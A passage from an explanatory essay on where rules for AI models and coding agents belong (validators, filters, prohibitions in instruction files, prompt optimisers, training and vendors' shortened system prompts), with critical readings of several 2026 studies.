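A validator checks an output's form. If another program needs a refund request as three named fields, software can restrict the model to that format as it writes, or repair the text afterwards. Dingler notes that restricting the model guarantees the format but can harm its reasoning, while repair doesn't restrict the model but may alter the answer. Neither method checks whether the refund amount is correct. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to take format definitions out of the prompt where possible and use the company's Structured Outputs feature.

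A company can use a separate filter, often another model, to check the meaning of each reply before sending it. Suppose 1% of Harrow's replies make a false promise, and a filter blocks 90% of those but also 2% of good replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would block 90 bad ones and 198 good ones. If the filter is a model with its own prompt, Harrow must maintain that prompt too.

### Written prohibitions compared with written advice

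Many rules can't become code because they call for judgement. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that prohibitions are the more useful kind of written rule for coding agents. The researchers collected 679 instruction files containing 25,532 rules and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times. Their "guardrails" are written prohibitions, so the study provides no evidence about enforcing rules in software.

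The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. The researchers ran the agent on each issue three times without rules and kept 58 that it solved once or twice, since rules could make a difference there. They then ran the agent on these 58 tasks with different instruction files.

| Rules in the file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Three random community files | 63.8% |
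| Hand-written best practices | 63.8% |
| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong kind of software | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right kind of software | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Only files already in CLAUDE.md format | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters more than what the rules are. Their evidence is that all seven rule files scored higher than no file, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), although no single file differed significantly from no file. But that calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, and all of them use the same run without rules. If that run scored low by chance, every file would look helpful. In the next experiment, the agent solved an average of 60.3% of the same tasks over three runs without rules. The seven files in the table averaged 59.6%,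 so the benefit may not exist.

Zhang and colleagues next varied the number of rules from zero to 50 and found no significant effect on task completion. This fits McMillan's finding that longer files didn't reduce compliance, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure compliance.

The evidence for prohibitions comes from an ablation of 18 hand-written rules on 35 tasks. The researchers removed one rule at a time and counted a change of more than five percentage points as an effect. The three rules that helped were all prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not modify unrelated files, and do not install new dependencies. The four that hurt were all positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style" and "handle edge cases". The other 11 had no clear effect.

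Removing the rule against unrelated refactoring had the largest effect, lowering success by 20 points, or seven tasks (p = 0.016). That result isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the 18 rules tested. The difference between prohibitions and positive instructions had a p-value of 0.029, but a test without the five-point cut-off gave about 0.13.

Other results in the same paper weaken the general advice to prefer prohibitions. The researchers tested sets of ten rules of the same type, and safety rules, which were mostly prohibitions, scored 60.3%, while process rules scored 63.8%. They also tested single rules on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved. The ban on new dependencies was among the worst, with four failures, compared with about two expected without the rule.

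*Signal or Noise?* (2026) provides some independent support. It studied five cases in which a web-development skill had improved an agent's results, and removed one part of the skill at a time. The lists of things to avoid were the only part with a reliable benefit, while positive rules made no difference on average. Code examples raised a DeepSeek model's score by 8.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet's by 15.3. The study included only cases where the skill had already helped, so it doesn't show how often prohibitions help.

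A team using a coding agent has some reason to try "do not refactor unrelated code" and to test general advice such as "handle edge cases" before keeping it. Neither study gives Harrow a reason to keep "Do not apologise".

### Letting software write the prompt

In DSPy, a framework for building AI applications, a developer specifies what a step receives and must return. An optimiser then searches for prompt wording that scores well on examples. The GEPA optimiser has a model study records of earlier attempts and propose new wording. Dingler compares this to the division in software between an interface, which people rely on, and the code behind it, which programmers can replace.

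If software can replace a phrase in a prompt and check the result, nobody has to remember why the phrase is there, which reduces one kind of debt. But the rules then depend on the tests, and a rule that no test covers can disappear in the next version.

Whether the prompt gets shorter depends on the scoring. If only correct answers count, removing a useless line does not raise the score. A team can subtract points for length, but then the optimiser may remove a rule that matters only in rare cases.

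*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines an instruction file that software found by search. The file had 16 sections and cut the average length of GPT-4.1-mini's code from 1,040.6 characters to 454.1 on 40 tasks. Removing the three sections on output format made the code 153 characters longer, but removing the four on process and budget made it five characters shorter. Those four sections, a quarter of the total, therefore did not measurably shorten the code, though they may have helped in other ways.

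People could understand that file well enough to sort its sections by purpose. By contrast, the optimiser in Dingler's test accepted a prompt that contained stray deliberation and ended partway through a guideline. Optimised prompts can be readable, but optimisation won't keep them that way unless someone checks for it.

A team could also plant useless rules and count how many the process keeps. *Cortex* tried this with skills, but the agent never opened the planted ones, so the result doesn't show whether the process would reject a useless skill the agent had read.

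Newer systems search over more than wording. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that Meta Context Engineering, which also adjusts tools and memory, solved 89.1% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.7% for a version designed by hand. Barbaste and colleagues describe another such system, Agentic Harness Engineering. In its ablation, the improvement came from tools, memory and the software between them, and changing only the system prompt didn't produce it. At least for coding agents, improving the tools may help more than improving the wording.

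### Training the behaviour into the model

A vendor can also train a model to behave as a prompt line requires and then delete the line. Anthropic once used the system prompt to tell Claude who was president, because the model's training data ended too early. Willison noticed that this line was gone from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge extended to January 2026.

*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggests that training had replaced some "hot-fix" instructions. That is plausible, but an outsider can't tell from a missing line whether Anthropic trained the model to follow the rule or no longer wanted it.

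Training is slower than editing a prompt, and a mistake is harder to undo, because changing a trained behaviour requires more training or a different model. Developers also can't find the behaviour by reading the model's weights as they would a prompt, so they have to test for it. Training can also spread a behaviour further than the vendor intended, as OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality did with mentions of goblins.

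A new model often needs new corrections as well. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 offers eight sample passages to adjust the model's habits. Two of them, both meant to stop the model from pausing too early, contain the same sentence, so a developer who copies both will start with a duplicate.

Training is also a poor way to give a model one company's policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that models will learn general advice about good code but can't have information about an organisation's own priorities. Harrow could train a customised version of a model on its refund limit, but would have to repeat the training whenever the limit or the underlying model changed.

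### Vendors that shortened their prompts in 2026

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 24, 2026) describes the largest reported cut. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In records of its staff's sessions, the company had found single requests with conflicting instructions, including "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think harder.

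| Old text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Write no comments by default, and never more than one short line | Told the model to match the surrounding code |
| Examples of how to use tools | Made the tools' own options clearer |
| Detailed guidance on code review and verification | Moved it into skills |
| Tool instructions in both the prompt and the tool description | Kept them only in the tool description |

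Anthropic says the rule on comments was wrong for some requests, but that it accepted the trade-off because older models wrote so many incorrect comments.

Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" but doesn't name the evaluations or give scores. Its 25-word limit had also passed the company's tests at first. Coding evaluations may miss behaviour changes that users care about, such as how well the agent explains its work. Since Anthropic moved some text into skills, the total instruction text probably fell by less than 80%.

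OpenAI's evidence concerns lean prompts in general, not a cut to a named product's prompt. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a guide with GPT-5.6 on July 9. In the company's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66% and costs by 33–67%. Some of the token saving is automatic because the harness resends the prompt at every step. The article concludes that developers who keep long, older AGENTS.md files are "actively degrading" their results, but a test of system prompts can't establish that for every project's file.

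Both vendors' results suggest that much of the text in older coding prompts had stopped helping. But another company can't tell from these results which lines to delete from its own prompt, especially if its product handles refunds instead of code.

### Where each kind of rule belongs

*ZORO* (2026) describes a user study of a tool that makes coding agents follow written rules. Participants enforced rules where correctness mattered and relaxed them where they wanted the agent to use judgement. The table applies a similar distinction.

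| Kind of rule | Best place | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on payments, private data or irreversible actions | Code or permissions, with a sentence so the model can explain the limit | Evidence that written rules fail, from tests and incidents; judgement on where to put each check |
| Output format for another program | Validator or structured output | Judgement, including vendor advice |
| How to use one tool | That tool's description | Judgement, with weak evidence from Anthropic's cut |
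| Steps for an occasional task | Conditional section or skill | Evidence that it saves tokens; judgement that the model will load it when needed |
| Limits on the scope of a coding task | Instruction file, as a prohibition | Weak evidence from two studies |
| General advice such as "handle edge cases" | Nowhere, unless a test shows that it helps | Weak evidence from one small ablation |
| Company policy that needs judgement, such as tone | One module of the system prompt | Judgement |
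| False promises to customers | System prompt, plus a filter if mistakes are costly | Judgement |
| Correction for one model's habit | Prompt section that loads only for that model, with a deletion condition | Evidence that models need different corrections; judgement on the method |
| Knowledge or behaviour that nearly every user wants | Training, with a temporary line until the new model arrives | Evidence from a few deleted lines; judgement on when training is worth the cost |
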